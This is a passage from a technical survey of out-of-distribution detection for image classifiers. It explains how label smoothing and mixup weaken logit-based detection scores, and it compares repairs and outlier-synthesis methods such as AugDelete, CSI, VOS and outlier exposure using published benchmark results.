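On ImageNet, the v2 version of ResNet-50 classifies 80.9% of test images correctly, compared with 76.2% for v1. The AUROC values for detecting new classes, averaged over near-OOD and far-OOD datasets, are:

| Score | v1 | v2 |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum logit | 0.830 | 0.728 |
| Energy | 0.827 | 0.529 |
| ASH | 0.840 | 0.535 |
| ViM | 0.824 | 0.570 |
| NNGuide | 0.867 | 0.658 |
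| Maximum softmax probability | 0.806 | 0.770 |
| GEN | 0.833 | 0.825 |
| Nearest neighbour | 0.806 | 0.799 |

The scores that depend on the size of the logits fell the most. The nearest-neighbour score, which uses only the features, and GEN, which uses only the softmax probabilities, hardly changed. Other networks show the same decline. For a Wide ResNet-50, the maximum logit's AUROC fell from 0.839 to 0.674 even though accuracy rose by three points.

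The energy score did even worse than the maximum logit, probably because it rises when the classifier is less certain of the label. It equals the maximum logit minus the natural logarithm of the maximum probability. Suppose a familiar image has a maximum logit of 6 and a maximum probability of 0.5, while an unfamiliar image has a maximum logit of 5 and a maximum probability of 0.1. Their energy scores are 6.7 and 7.3, so the unfamiliar image ranks higher. If the maximum logits were 20 and 15, the familiar image would still rank higher with the same probabilities. ASH, ViM and NNGuide all build on the energy score, so they share this weakness.

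### Which part of the recipe is responsible

The v2 recipe differs from v1 in several ways, so Xiong and colleagues added the changes one at a time. Besides softened labels, the changes included random erasing, TrivialAugment (which applies one random operation to each image, such as changing its brightness), longer training, and averaging the weights over training. They trained ResNet-18 networks on ImageNet-200, a 200-class subset of ImageNet, and repeated each run with three random seeds.

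| Change to the v1 recipe | Accuracy | AUROC, maximum logit | AUROC, nearest neighbour |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.4% | 0.870 | 0.865 |
| Label smoothing | 86.9% | 0.840 | 0.863 |
| Plain mixup | 87.1% | 0.865 | 0.861 |
| CutMix | 86.3% | 0.825 | 0.852 |
| Mixup and CutMix | 86.9% | 0.851 | 0.856 |
| Random erasing | 86.5% | 0.868 | 0.858 |
| TrivialAugment | 87.0% | 0.868 | 0.857 |
| Longer training | 87.0% | 0.870 | 0.865 |
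| Weight averaging | 86.4% | 0.878 | 0.864 |
| Full v2 recipe | 88.1% | 0.820 | 0.866 |

Label smoothing and CutMix caused most of the drop in the maximum logit's AUROC. When Xiong and colleagues blame "mixup", they mean plain mixup and CutMix together, as in the v2 recipe. Plain mixup alone lowered AUROC by only half a point, partly because the recipe mostly uses very uneven blends. With more even blends, AUROC fell to 0.847 and then to 0.818. CutMix still lowered it more than plain mixup did at the same setting.

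The AUROC rose from 0.840 to 0.847 when label smoothing moved 50% of the label instead of 10%, then fell to 0.813 at 95%.

Results on smaller images are less uniform. On CIFAR-100, label smoothing lowered the maximum logit's AUROC by only one point, while mixup and CutMix together lowered it by five. On CIFAR-10, TrivialAugment raised the maximum logit's AUROC from 0.893 to 0.937, and the full v2 recipe raised the nearest-neighbour AUROC from 0.918 to 0.950. The v2 recipe can therefore improve the features for detection even when it harms the logits.

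*Uncertainty Estimation via Hyperspherical Confidence Mapping* (2026) also found that the effect of mixup depends on the score. Adding mixup lowered the AUROC by 3.6 points for the maximum softmax probability and 15.3 points for energy, but raised it by 2.5 points for nearest neighbour. The paper's own detector, which relies on the geometry of a sphere, gained 6.4 points from mixup.

### How softened labels shrink the largest logit

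Xiong and colleagues explain the decline with two propositions. The first concerns a single training step. For cross-entropy, the gradient of the loss with respect to the logit of class i is

gradient = pᵢ − yᵢ

where pᵢ is the network's probability for the class and yᵢ is the label's value for it. Training moves against the gradient, so a negative value pushes the logit up and a positive one pushes it down.

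Suppose a network with 1,000 classes gives the correct class a probability of 0.95. With an ordinary label, the gradient of the loss with respect to that class's logit is 0.95 − 1 = −0.05, so training raises the logit. Label smoothing with ε = 0.1 lowers the target from 1 to 0.9001. The gradient becomes 0.95 − 0.9001, or about +0.05, so training lowers the logit. When the top class is correct, smoothing adds ε(1 − 1/K) to the gradient for its logit, where K is the number of classes.

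A network trained on ordinary labels can keep reducing the loss by widening the gap between the correct logit and the rest. With label smoothing, the loss is lowest at a gap of log(0.9001/0.0001), or about 9.1, and widening the gap further increases the loss. This limits only the gap, but in practice the average logit tends to stay near zero, so a smaller gap also means a smaller maximum logit.

The argument for mixup is weaker. It uses an approximation of the mixup loss, under which mixup changes the gradient for the top class i by

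change in gradient = Σₖ≠ᵢ pₖ [1 + pᵢ log(pₖ/pᵢ)]

The proposition requires this to be zero or more, but for two classes with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, it equals 0.1 × [1 + 0.9 × log(1/9)], or about −0.10. The approximation can therefore imply that mixup raises the largest logit when predictions are confident.

Measurements on ImageNet-200 showed that mixup and label smoothing both clearly reduced the maximum logits, while random erasing and TrivialAugment hardly affected them. Mixup would be expected to have this effect because it trains the network to produce small gaps between logits on many images. For a blend labelled 0.7 "dog" and 0.3 "cat", the loss is lowest when the "dog" logit exceeds the "cat" logit by log(0.7/0.3), or only about 0.85.

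### When smaller logits change the ranking

Smaller logits do not by themselves harm detection. If every image's maximum logit fell by 8, or by 40%, the ranking of the images, and therefore the AUROC, would stay the same. Under the second proposition, detection suffers if the maximum logit falls by a larger proportion for familiar images than for unfamiliar ones.

Let s_in and s_out be the original maximum logits of a familiar and an unfamiliar image, and let r_in and r_out be the proportions they lose. The familiar image still ranks higher if

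(1 − r_in) s_in ≥ (1 − r_out) s_out

For example, suppose the familiar image starts at 20 and the unfamiliar one at 15. A 40% cut takes the first to 12, and a 15% cut takes the second to 12.75, so their order flips. With these cuts, any unfamiliar image that started between about 14.1 and 20 would overtake this familiar image.

Every pair that flips lowers the AUROC. The proof assumes that the familiar logits are not negative and that r_in and r_out are constant, or at least that the smallest familiar cut exceeds the largest unfamiliar one. Real cuts vary from image to image, so the proposition is a simplified model of the decline. It also assumes that the familiar cut is larger, which Xiong and colleagues did find when they measured it for both label smoothing and mixup.

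### Why familiar images lose more

Research on a neighbouring task helps to explain the unequal cuts. In selective classification, the system rejects inputs that the classifier is likely to get wrong, even if they are familiar. Xia, Laurent and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Understanding Why Label Smoothing Degrades Selective Classification*, showed that smoothing affects the largest logit differently depending on whether the prediction is right. It adds these amounts to the gradient:

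correct prediction: ε − ε/K

wrong prediction: −ε/K

With ε = 0.1 and 1,000 classes, label smoothing changes the loss gradient on the largest logit by 0.0999 when the network is right and by −0.0001 when it is wrong. Smoothing therefore pushes that logit down on correct predictions and very slightly up on mistakes, so correct predictions lose much of the extra confidence that set them apart.

The same reasoning plausibly extends to images from new classes. Training suppresses the logits of familiar images directly, but affects those of unfamiliar images only through the network's shared weights. However, Xia and colleagues did not test OOD detection, and different scores can work best for detecting OOD images and for finding a classifier's mistakes. The energy score, for example, was much worse than the maximum softmax probability at finding mistakes.

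They tested covariate shift by mixing ordinary ImageNet photographs with sketches of the same classes. They trained ResNet-50 networks with only crops and flips, so that mixup could not affect the result, and accepted the 10% of images with the highest softmax confidence. The network mislabelled 6.4% of the accepted sketches without smoothing, 17.8% with smoothing of ε = 0.1, and 27.4% with ε = 0.3. For a small vision transformer, the rate rose from 6.3% to 11.9% and 20.0%. Yet smoothing lowered the ResNet's error rate over the full mixture. A training method can therefore make a classifier more accurate under covariate shift while making its confidence less useful for deciding which answers to trust.

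Xia and colleagues repair the ranking by dividing the largest logit by the overall size of the logits:

normalised maximum logit = maxᵢ fᵢ / (Σₖ |fₖ|ᵗ)^(1/t)

Logit normalisation scores each prediction by dividing its largest logit by the t-norm of all the logits, with the power t chosen on validation images. The average logit is subtracted first, which makes little difference because it is already near zero. For example, the logits (4, 2) and (6, 4) give the same softmax probabilities. Dividing with t = 2, without the subtraction, gives scores of 0.89 and 0.83, so the pair with the higher maximum logit gets the lower score. In networks trained with label smoothing, mistakes tend to have higher maximum logits than correct predictions with the same softmax probability, so normalisation moves mistakes down the confidence ranking. It did little for networks trained without smoothing, where the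 maximum logit carried no such extra information.

### Damage beyond the last layer

Krumpl and colleagues independently found the same decline in their larger comparison of training recipes. With ResNet-50 networks trained on all of ImageNet and iNaturalist's photographs of plants as OOD data, the FPR95 was:

| Training | Maximum logit | ReAct |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 30.6% | 16.8% |
| Mixup | 57.7% | 40.5% |
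| CutMix | 70.9% | 58.5% |
| torchvision v2 | 77.5% | 88.6% |

Here, unlike on ImageNet-200, plain mixup considerably weakened detection. ReAct went from clearly better than the maximum logit to clearly worse. The activation pattern that ReAct relies on changed gradually from the baseline to v2.

Mixup and CutMix also made the features less spread out, shortened the feature vectors and concentrated their variation in fewer directions. The v2 recipe changed the features most, increasing the share of near-zero activations more than a hundredfold. The nearest-neighbour score normalises the length of each feature vector, which may be one reason its performance drops less.

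In most of the networks Krumpl and colleagues studied, detectors separated OOD images better from correctly classified familiar images than from misclassified ones. In networks trained with mixup or CutMix, this difference nearly disappeared, which fits the idea that softened labels remove the extra confidence of correct predictions.

### AugDelete: retraining the last layer

The largest effect of softened labels is on the logits, so Xiong and colleagues' first repair, AugDelete, replaces only the weights that produce them:

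1. Pass the training images through the network once, without augmentation, and store their features.
2. Train the final layer alone on these features, using cross-entropy and ordinary labels.
3. Compute the detector's score from the new logits.

The method takes little compute because it trains only the final layer. Xiong and colleagues trained that layer for 15 passes over the stored features. Using 10% of the training images gave a large improvement, and 20% to 30% gave the full benefit.

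On the v2 ResNet-50, AugDelete raised the maximum logit's AUROC from 0.728 to 0.831, about the same as v1's, and lowered accuracy by only 0.6 points. But the recovery looks less complete at a fixed threshold, where the FPR95 fell from 84.7% to 63.1%, still ten points worse than v1's 53.0%.

AugDelete cannot repair the features. The nearest-neighbour score does not use the final layer, so its AUROC stayed at 0.799. NNGuide combines features with logits, and its AUROC recovered from 0.658 to 0.775 but remained well below v1's 0.867.

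The networks trained on ImageNet-200 with one change at a time show this limit more directly. For the network trained with label smoothing, AugDelete raised the maximum logit's AUROC from 0.840 to 0.849, compared with 0.870 for v1. For the one trained with mixup and CutMix, the AUROC rose from 0.851 to 0.858. Retraining the final layer therefore left most of the loss in place. A linear layer can enlarge features that have become too small, but it cannot recover distinctions that the features have lost.

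Retraining the whole network without the augmentations is not a reliable alternative to retraining only the final layer. It lowered the ResNet-50's FPR95 to 58.1%, but for Swin-T, an image transformer, it gave an AUROC of 0.825, compared with 0.860 for final-layer retraining. It also reduced accuracy slightly more for both models.

### Blended images as near-unfamiliar examples

The other repairs change how the network trains on blends. A picture that is half dog and half cat belongs fully to neither class, so it resembles a near-OOD image. Xiong and colleagues tested this with the maximum logit and found that as the two images were mixed more equally, blends became easier to tell from ordinary images and harder to tell from real OOD images.

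Training with mixup made blended images harder to distinguish from ordinary ones. Xiong and colleagues infer that it also makes OOD images harder to detect, because the logits of OOD images resemble those of blends. But the resemblance is in only one score, and an OOD image of an aeroplane need not have the same features as a blend of two pets.

RegMixup, from 2022, keeps the ordinary images in training and adds the blends as a second term:

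RegMixup loss = ℓ(f(x), y) + ℓ(f(x_mix), y_mix)

Here f(x) is the network's vector of class probabilities, as in the augmented loss. The first term trains the network to be highly confident on ordinary images. Plain mixup uses only the second term, which trains it to be less confident on blends.

On ImageNet-200, RegMixup restored the maximum logit's AUROC to 0.870, the same as v1, and raised accuracy to 87.6%. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, it improved on v1 by about two points. But the blends had to be fairly even. When most were uneven, the AUROC on ImageNet-200 was only 0.815. An uneven blend looks almost like an ordinary image but has a softened label, which may undo the effect of the first term.

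RegMixup also did better than mixup in Krumpl and colleagues' results. Averaged over 21 detectors and eight datasets, the FPR95 was 42.1% for the baseline, 45.9% for RegMixup and 52.9% for mixup.

#### AugRevise

RegMixup does not directly require ordinary images to score higher than blends. AugRevise adds a term that does. Let A be the sum of exp(fₖ) over all logits fₖ of an ordinary image, and B the same sum for a blend made from it. If c is the larger of the two mixing shares, the extra loss is

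separation loss = −(1 − t) log(1 − v) − t log v

where v = B/(A + B) and t = c/(1 + c)

This is lowest when v = t, or B/A = c. The ordinary image's energy score, log A, should therefore exceed the blend's by log(1/c). The target difference is about 0.36 for a blend of 70% and 30%, and log 2, about 0.69, for an even blend. Xiong and colleagues describe the target as a ratio between maximum logits, but the formula sets a difference between energy scores.

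The full method trains with the RegMixup loss and the separation loss, keeps random erasing and TrivialAugment, and leaves out label smoothing. It then applies AugDelete to the final layer. On ImageNet-200, it reached an AUROC of 0.879 and an FPR95 of 41.7%, compared with 0.870 and 46.9% for v1. Adding label smoothing back lowered the AUROC to 0.872.

On the full ImageNet, the repairs offer different compromises between accuracy and detection. These are the results for ResNet-50 with the maximum logit:

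| Version | Accuracy | AUROC | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| v1 | 76.2% | 0.830 | 53.0% |
| v2 | 80.9% | 0.728 | 84.7% |
| v2 with AugDelete | 80.3% | 0.831 | 63.1% |
| v2, then 10 epochs of AugRevise | 79.9% | 0.846 | 54.0% |
| AugRevise from scratch | 77.7% | 0.848 | 49.1% |

Training from scratch with AugRevise gives the best detection, but accuracy is more than three points lower than v2's. The comparison is uneven because the AugRevise network trained for 100 epochs (passes through the training data) and v2 for 600. Fine-tuning v2 with AugRevise keeps most of v2's accuracy and nearly matches the best AUROC, so it may be the most useful choice for someone who already has a v2 network.

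### Evidence from transformers

*Diagnosing Pretrained Models for Out-of-distribution Detection* also applies AugDelete to newer architectures. For the v2 version of ViT-B/16, AugDelete raised the maximum logit's AUROC from 0.759 to 0.859 and lowered accuracy by only 0.1 points. On far-OOD data, the FPR95 fell from 79.2% to 30.3%. The AUROC rose from 0.802 to 0.860 for Swin-T and from 0.805 to 0.841 for ConvNeXt. Retraining one layer helped all three, so a good part of their weakness came from the logits rather than the architecture. These networks had no v1 versions to compare with, so the results do not show how much detection performance they had lost.

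In 2026, Krumpl and colleagues tested four ViT-B/16 networks trained on ImageNet with different recipes. The transformers were more accurate than the ResNets but did not detect OOD images better. Scores based on distances or feature statistics still worked fairly well, while methods that reshape activations did much worse. This matches the pattern in the ResNets, but the recipes differ in too many ways to isolate the effect of mixup or label smoothing. Xia and colleagues ran a cleaner test of label smoothing on a small vision transformer, though only for detecting the classifier's mistakes.

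## Altered images used as examples of the unfamiliar

AugRevise trains a network to score blended images as less familiar than ordinary ones. Other methods use rotated pictures or artificial points in feature space in a similar way. These methods reverse the usual purpose of augmentation, because the network learns to tell the altered copy from the original instead of treating the two alike.

### Predicting the rotation

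In rotation prediction, a program turns each training image by 0°, 90°, 180° and 270°, and the network has to identify the angle. Nobody needs to label anything, because the program knows which angle it used. Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues (2019), in *Using Self-Supervised Learning Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty*, added this task to an ordinary classifier. A second output layer, the rotation head, reads the same features as the class layer and gives each angle a probability. The training loss is

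loss = ℓ(f(x), y) + λ · R(x), where R(x) = −¼ Σᵣ log q(r | x turned by r)

Here q is the probability the head assigns to the correct angle r. If q is 0.9 at every angle, R is about 0.11. If the head assigns equal probability to all four angles, q is 0.25 and R is log 4, or about 1.39.

The network has practised only on familiar objects, so it tends to be worse at judging the orientation of unfamiliar ones. The score therefore combines confidence about the class with success on the rotation task:

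rotation score = KL(U‖f(x)) − R(x)

U gives every class the same probability, so the first term is large when the classifier is confident. A large rotation loss is a sign of unfamiliarity, so it has to be subtracted from the first term, although the paper prints a plus sign between them.

With CIFAR-10 as the familiar data, rotation prediction raised the average AUROC over eight OOD datasets to 0.962, from 0.914 for the maximum softmax probability. AUROC rose from 0.879 to 0.974 on textures, but only from 0.872 to 0.909 on CIFAR-100, the dataset most like the training images. Rotation prediction also raised accuracy on corrupted images from 72.3% to 76.9%, with a gain of 11.6 points on Gaussian noise. One training method can therefore help with both detection and robustness, although the two gains come from separate experiments that appear to weight the rotation loss differently.

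Predicting how an image was altered can also help detect OOD images without class labels. Hendrycks and colleagues trained networks on one CIFAR-10 class at a time to predict rotations and small shifts, then tested them with the other nine classes as OOD data. The average AUROC was 0.901, compared with 0.873 for a network trained to separate the class from a large collection of real outliers. In a similar comparison on 30 ImageNet classes, predicting alterations gave 0.857 and training on outliers gave 0.561.

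Rotation prediction is less reliable when the new class differs from the training classes only in detail. In *Detecting semantic anomalies* (2019), it gave mixed results on dog breeds held out of training. A network can predict a dog's rotation from its legs and outline, which reveal little about its breed.

### CSI: pulling some copies together and pushing others apart

Contrastive learning trains a network by comparing images instead of labelling them. A program makes two mildly altered copies of every image in a batch, using random crops, mirror flips and colour changes. For a copy a whose partner is b, the loss is

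contrastive loss = −log [exp(sim(a, b)/τ) / Σ_c exp(sim(a, c)/τ)]

where sim is the cosine of the angle between two feature vectors, τ is a constant, and c runs over all the other copies in the batch, including b. The loss falls when a moves closer to its partner and away from everything else.

*CSI*, short for "contrasting shifted instances" (Tack, Mo and colleagues, 2020), changed contrastive learning by treating rotated copies of an image as different images. It rotates each photograph to all four angles before applying the mild alterations, which yields eight copies, two per angle. Training pulls an upright copy towards the other upright copy and pushes it away from the six rotated ones and from other photographs.

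Suppose an upright copy of a dog has a similarity of 0.9 to its partner and 0.1 to a picture of a cat. With τ = 0.5, the loss is 0.18. If a turned copy of the dog, also at 0.9, joins the comparison, the loss jumps to 0.79. Training can bring it down to 0.34 by reducing the similarity of the turned copy to 0.1. The complete objective adds rotation prediction:

CSI loss = contrastive loss over all turned copies + λ · rotation loss, with λ = 1

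To score a new image, CSI rotates it by each angle and finds the most similar training image at that angle. It multiplies the similarity by the length of the new image's feature vector, since contrastive training tends to give familiar images longer vectors. It then sums these products over the angles and adds the rotation head's outputs for the correct angles.

In the one-class test on CIFAR-10, CSI reached an AUROC of 0.943. Tack and colleagues also tried six alterations in both roles, starting from plain contrastive learning, which had an AUROC of 0.879. The second column shows how well the plain network already distinguished altered images from originals.

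| Alteration | AUROC for detecting the alteration | New classes, copies pulled together | New classes, copies pushed apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cutout | 0.795 | 0.843 | 0.885 |
| Edge filter | 0.692 | 0.850 | 0.883 |
| Gaussian noise | 0.744 | 0.855 | 0.893 |
| Blur | 0.760 | 0.880 | 0.892 |
| Shuffled pieces | 0.838 | 0.731 | 0.907 |
| Rotation | 0.852 | 0.765 | 0.943 |

All six alterations helped as negatives, meaning copies to push away from the originals, and the two that changed the images most helped most. Pulling rotated or shuffled copies towards the originals made detection much worse. But a network can learn to ignore blur, by pulling blurred copies towards the originals, and still detect new classes as well as before.

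Some invariance is necessary for detection. When Tack and colleagues stopped using crops as a mild alteration, the AUROC fell to 0.557, and without colour jitter it fell to 0.788. Without such alterations, a network can match two copies of an image by incidental details and does not have to learn much about the object.

CSI also helped classifiers trained with labels. On 30 ImageNet classes, a contrastive loss based on class labels raised accuracy from an ordinary classifier's 94.3% to 96.9% but lowered AUROC on five of eight OOD datasets. Adding rotated copies as negatives kept the higher accuracy and raised AUROC above the ordinary classifier's on all eight.

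### One rotation, ignored or detected

If a network's features were the same at all four angles, the rotation head would receive the same vector and give the same four probabilities for each. The rotation loss R could then never fall below log 4, the value for guessing. So if the head predicts rotation better than guessing, the features are not invariant to rotation. This is the counterpart of the earlier proof that no score can detect a change that leaves the features the same.

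The conflict applies only within a single set of features. The class layer can ignore a direction in feature space that the rotation head uses, so one network could label an upside-down dog correctly and also flag the picture as unfamiliar. Whether a network should flag rotated pictures depends on the kind of images it handles.

Rotating a handwritten 6 by 180 degrees makes it a 9. A classifier must not ignore this rotation, but if 9 is one of its classes, it should not treat the result as unfamiliar. CSI would push the rotated 6 away from real nines that look the same. But if the system is trained only on sixes, the rotated copy is a good example of what to flag.

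Satellite images have no natural upright position, and rotating one does not change what it shows. If all orientations are equally common, a model cannot tell how far an image has been rotated, so it learns nothing from predicting the rotation. It is better to train the model to treat rotated copies as the same image. Tack and colleagues count aerial photographs, steel surfaces and textiles among such images. When they trained on textures, detection was worse than with plain contrastive learning if they used rotated images as negatives, and better if they used noisy ones.

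An upside-down street scene is implausible because the sky is below the road, though it still shows the same objects. Training a network to represent such copies differently from the originals can teach it how streets are normally laid out. But the same sensitivity could make it flag an overturned car as unfamiliar, even though a driving system needs to recognise one.

The best task depends on the kind of image. *Self-Supervised Representation Learning for Visual Anomaly Detection* (2020) found that solving jigsaw puzzles worked better than rotation prediction on pictures of clothing, while rotation did best on ImageNet. For repetitive textures, *Self-Supervised Texture Image Anomaly Detection By Fusing Normalizing Flow and Dictionary Learning* (2022) replaced rotation with CutPaste, which imitates a local defect by copying a patch of the image elsewhere in it. In the benchmark *OpenOOD*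 (2022), CutPaste had an AUROC of 0.912 on industrial defects but 0.465, slightly worse than chance, on handwritten digits from new classes.

### Does ordinary augmentation drift too far?

An augmentation that keeps the original label can also produce images that resemble unknown classes. Azizmalayeri and Rohban (2022), in *OOD Augmentation May Be at Odds with Open-Set Recognition*, argue that this teaches a network to accept what it should flag. They measure how far augmented data drift from the original data in two ways, both with a network trained without augmentation:

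drift ratio = average loss on altered images / average loss on original images

drift AUROC = AUROC of the maximum softmax probability for telling originals from altered images

Among ordinary augmentations on CIFAR-10, the drift ratio ranged from 382 for Cutout to 21,286 for mixup. The values are probably so large because the network's loss on the original images is close to zero. The drift AUROC, where 0.5 would mean no detectable drift, is easier to interpret. It was 0.60 for Cutout, 0.73 for AutoAugment and 0.90 for rotation.

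They then trained small vision transformers on six of the ten classes in each dataset and used the other four as new classes. The networks had been pretrained on computer-generated fractals, to limit what they already knew about the new classes. The AUROC of the maximum softmax probability was:

| Augmentation during training | Handwritten digits | House numbers | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cutout | 0.985 | 0.942 | 0.768 |
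| RandAugment | 0.974 | 0.947 | 0.805 |
| AutoAugment | 0.980 | 0.944 | 0.820 |
| Flips and rotations | 0.957 | 0.899 | 0.746 |
| Flips, rotations and AutoAugment | 0.946 | 0.866 | 0.795 |

The results on digits fit the claim well. A mirrored 2 looks much like a 5, so a network that learns to call it "2" may confidently accept fives it has never seen. On CIFAR-10, however, Cutout drifted least but did worse than AutoAugment, and adding AutoAugment to flips and rotations helped. Azizmalayeri and Rohban explain this by saying that augmented images must also be varied enough to prevent overfitting. They give no formula for weighing variety against drift, so the two requirements together could explain almost any result.

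Their grouping also hides differences between datasets. They class flips as high-drift, but on CIFAR-10 flips caused less drift than AutoAugment by both measures. Mirrored digits often look unnatural, unlike mirrored animals.

Later evidence supports the narrow claim about rotation-like changes better than the general one about drift. Xiong and colleagues tested detection using the maximum logit. Label smoothing, which leaves images unchanged, weakened detection on ImageNet-200, while TrivialAugment, which alters them, improved it on CIFAR-10. In a larger benchmark, Zhang and colleagues found that augmentations helped in both standard and full-spectrum detection. The methods they considered included style transfer, which changes images drastically. The effect of an alteration seems to depend more on what the altered image resembles and what happens to its label than on how much the image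 changes.

### Outliers made in feature space

Rotation supplies only one kind of unfamiliar example. Du, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *VOS*, or "virtual outlier synthesis", skip the image and create outliers directly as feature vectors. These have far fewer dimensions than images, which makes them easier to generate. The method has four steps, repeated throughout training:

1. Compute the average features of each class and a shared covariance matrix, as for the Mahalanobis score.
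2. Draw random points from each class's Gaussian and keep only the least likely ones.
3. Pass these points through the final layer to get their logits and free energy E.
4. Train a small extra network φ to separate them from real images by their energy.

If P = 1/(1 + exp(φ(E))) is the estimated probability that an input is familiar, the extra loss is

outlier loss = −average of log P over real images − average of log(1 − P) over virtual outliers

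Du and colleagues applied this mainly to object detection, in which a network locates and labels each object in a picture. They trained on street scenes and used objects from MS-COCO, a collection of everyday photographs, as OOD data. The FPR95 was 60.1% for the energy score, 47.1% for CSI and 44.3% for VOS. The standard measure of detection quality on familiar objects fell from 31.2 to 30.6 with CSI and was 31.3 with VOS.

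VOS assumes that each class's features follow a Gaussian distribution, which Müller and Hein found describes many networks' features poorly. *Non-Parametric Outlier Synthesis* (NPOS; Tao, Du and colleagues, 2023) drops this assumption. It finds the training images whose features lie farthest from their k-th nearest neighbour, and so probably near the edge of the familiar data. It then adds random noise to those features and keeps the results that land farthest from any cluster. On 100 ImageNet classes, with the same pretrained network, NPOS had an average FPR95 of 5.8%, compared with 19.2% for VOS and 41.9% for ordinary fine-tuning. Accuracy was almost unchanged.

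Clusters can border on each other, though, so adding noise to a point at the edge of one may move it into another. *OVOR* (2024) warns that NPOS can produce outliers that lie among the training samples. Training on these outliers then penalises the network for recognising familiar images.

The early gains have not held up well in later comparisons. *Learning to Augment Distributions for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Wang, Fang and colleagues, 2023) reports an FPR95 of 33.6% for VOS and 33.2% for the plain energy score on CIFAR-10, and 73.8% and 69.8% on CIFAR-100. CSI did better, with 20.5% and 61.1%, but a variant of the nearest-neighbour score beat it on both datasets. *Synthesizing Near-Boundary OOD Samples for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) lists 41.3% for VOS, 39.9% for energy and 37.9% for NPOS on all 1,000 ImageNet classes, so NPOS keeps little of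 the advantage it had with 100 classes.

### Outliers made with image generators

Li and colleagues return to making images in their method, SynOOD, because image generators have improved. A multimodal language model lists the background elements of a training photograph, such as the bamboo and railing around a panda, and a diffusion model repaints the picture from that list. An ordinary ResNet-50 computes the energy score of the result, and the gradient of that score adjusts the random noise from which the diffusion model starts. After three rounds, background elements have replaced the panda, but the setting and style remain.

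SynOOD fine-tunes CLIP, a model that matches images with text, to match these pictures with labels outside the 1,000 classes. Its average FPR95 on four OOD datasets was 14.3%, compared with 25.4% for the method it builds on and 17.5% for the best earlier method. When Li and colleagues generated the outliers directly from the outside labels instead of by editing images, the FPR95 was 21.9%.

Keeping the background makes sense. *Predictive Sample Assignment for Semantically Coherent Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) points out that outliers from another dataset differ from the familiar images in appearance as well as class, so a detector may learn the difference in appearance. An outlier made from a training photograph has fewer such differences for the detector to learn.

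However, ordinary augmentation, which treats altered copies of an image as the same, remains a strong competitor to SynOOD. On near-OOD data, where near-boundary examples should help most, SynOOD's AUROC was 0.776, compared with 0.822 for a network trained on ImageNet with AugMix and scored with ASH. On far-OOD data the two were almost equal, at 0.962 and 0.961. The comparison is uneven because the AugMix network trained on all 1.2 million ImageNet images, while SynOOD used 50,000.

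*Geometrically Constrained Outlier Synthesis* (2026) describes a 2025 method that generates more varied outliers using Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a sampling technique from physics. *Out-of-Distribution Object Detection in Street Scenes via Synthetic Outlier Exposure* (2026) found that the quality of the outliers' annotations mattered more than their number.

### Augmenting the outliers themselves

Outlier exposure trains a classifier to be uncertain on a collection of real, unrelated images, which can also be augmented. In 2019, Hendrycks and colleagues combined outlier exposure with rotation prediction. They rotated and shifted the outliers in the same way as the familiar images so that the network could not use the alterations to tell the two groups apart. The combination raised the one-class AUROC on CIFAR-10 from 0.901 to 0.956.

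Wang and colleagues' method, Distributional-Augmented OOD Learning (DAL), alters the collected outliers to cover kinds that the collection lacks. Let A be the distribution of the collected outliers and O the distribution of the outliers the system will meet in use. The Wasserstein distance W(O, A) is the smallest average distance that samples of A must move to match O. DAL considers every distribution within Wasserstein distance ρ of A and trains the network on the one where the network performs worst.

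Searching all those distributions directly is impossible, but a known theorem reduces the problem to moving one outlier at a time. For each outlier with features e, DAL looks for the shift p that maximises

outlier loss at (e + p) − γ · (size of p)

The outlier loss is high when the classifier is confident, so the search finds the altered outlier that the classifier most confidently labels as a familiar image. The penalty γ keeps the average shift near ρ. DAL takes ten gradient steps to find p, then trains the network to be uncertain there.

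The guarantee concerns the expected loss on familiar images plus α times the expected loss on real outliers. With high probability,

expected loss ≤ best achievable worst-case loss + αL · max(W(O, A) − ρ, 0) + sampling error

Here L limits how quickly the outlier loss can change as an input moves. If αL is 0.1 and the real outliers are at distance 5, the penalty for the mismatch is 0.5 under ordinary outlier exposure. It falls to 0.2 with ρ = 3 and to zero with ρ = 5.

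However, a larger radius raises the first term. If the altered outliers reach the familiar images, the network would have to be both confident and uncertain about the same inputs, so even the best achievable loss is high. The bound is therefore lowest when the radius is large enough to reach the real outliers but too small to reach the familiar data. Nobody can check in advance whether the radius reaches the real outliers, because W(O, A) depends on outliers the system has not encountered. Tamang and colleagues note that detecting everything outside the training distribution is provably impossible without assumptions, and the assumption here is that the real outliers lie close to the collected ones.

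The theorem also requires bounded losses, a finite L and a network that minimises the worst-case training loss exactly. In practice, DAL uses gradient steps to find approximate solutions. It measures distance between features, which change during training, so a fixed radius may not correspond to a fixed set of images.

DAL works well in experiments despite these gaps. With 80 Million Tiny Images as the outlier collection, it lowered the average FPR95 from outlier exposure's 4.7% to 2.7% on CIFAR-10 and from 43.1% to 29.7% on CIFAR-100. With CIFAR-10 as the familiar data and CIFAR-100 as the unfamiliar, the FPR95 fell from 29.4% to 25.5%, but the AUROC barely changed, from 0.942 to 0.943. The radius affected the results, as the theory suggests, and training could fail when both the radius and the gradient steps were large.

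## Training on outliers and its cost under corruption

DAL builds on outlier exposure, which trains a classifier to be uncertain about real images from other classes. Outlier exposure makes new classes much easier to detect and hardly changes accuracy on ordinary test images. But accuracy on corrupted images of familiar classes can fall by ten points or more.

### The two losses

Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, added a penalty to the usual classification loss. If the network gives an outlier x′ the class probabilities p₁ to p_K, the penalty is

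u(x′) = −(1/K) Σᵢ log pᵢ

and the full loss is

average of ℓ(f(x), y) over familiar images + λ · average of u(x′) over outliers

The penalty is lowest, at log K, when every class has the same probability. If a cat-and-dog classifier labels an aeroplane "dog" with probability 0.95, the penalty is 1.52. It falls to 0.69 if both labels get 0.5.

After fine-tuning with this loss, the AUROC of the maximum softmax probability rose from 0.893 to 0.978 on CIFAR-10 and from 0.827 to 0.977 on a set of newsgroup posts. The outliers did not have to resemble the test images. A house-number classifier got better at detecting emojis after training with photographs of natural scenes and objects as outliers. Their variety mattered more, since a CIFAR-100 classifier hardly improved when its outliers came from the ten classes of CIFAR-10. Noisy copies of the training images did not work as outliers, because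 the network memorised the noise and did not get better at detecting other unfamiliar images.

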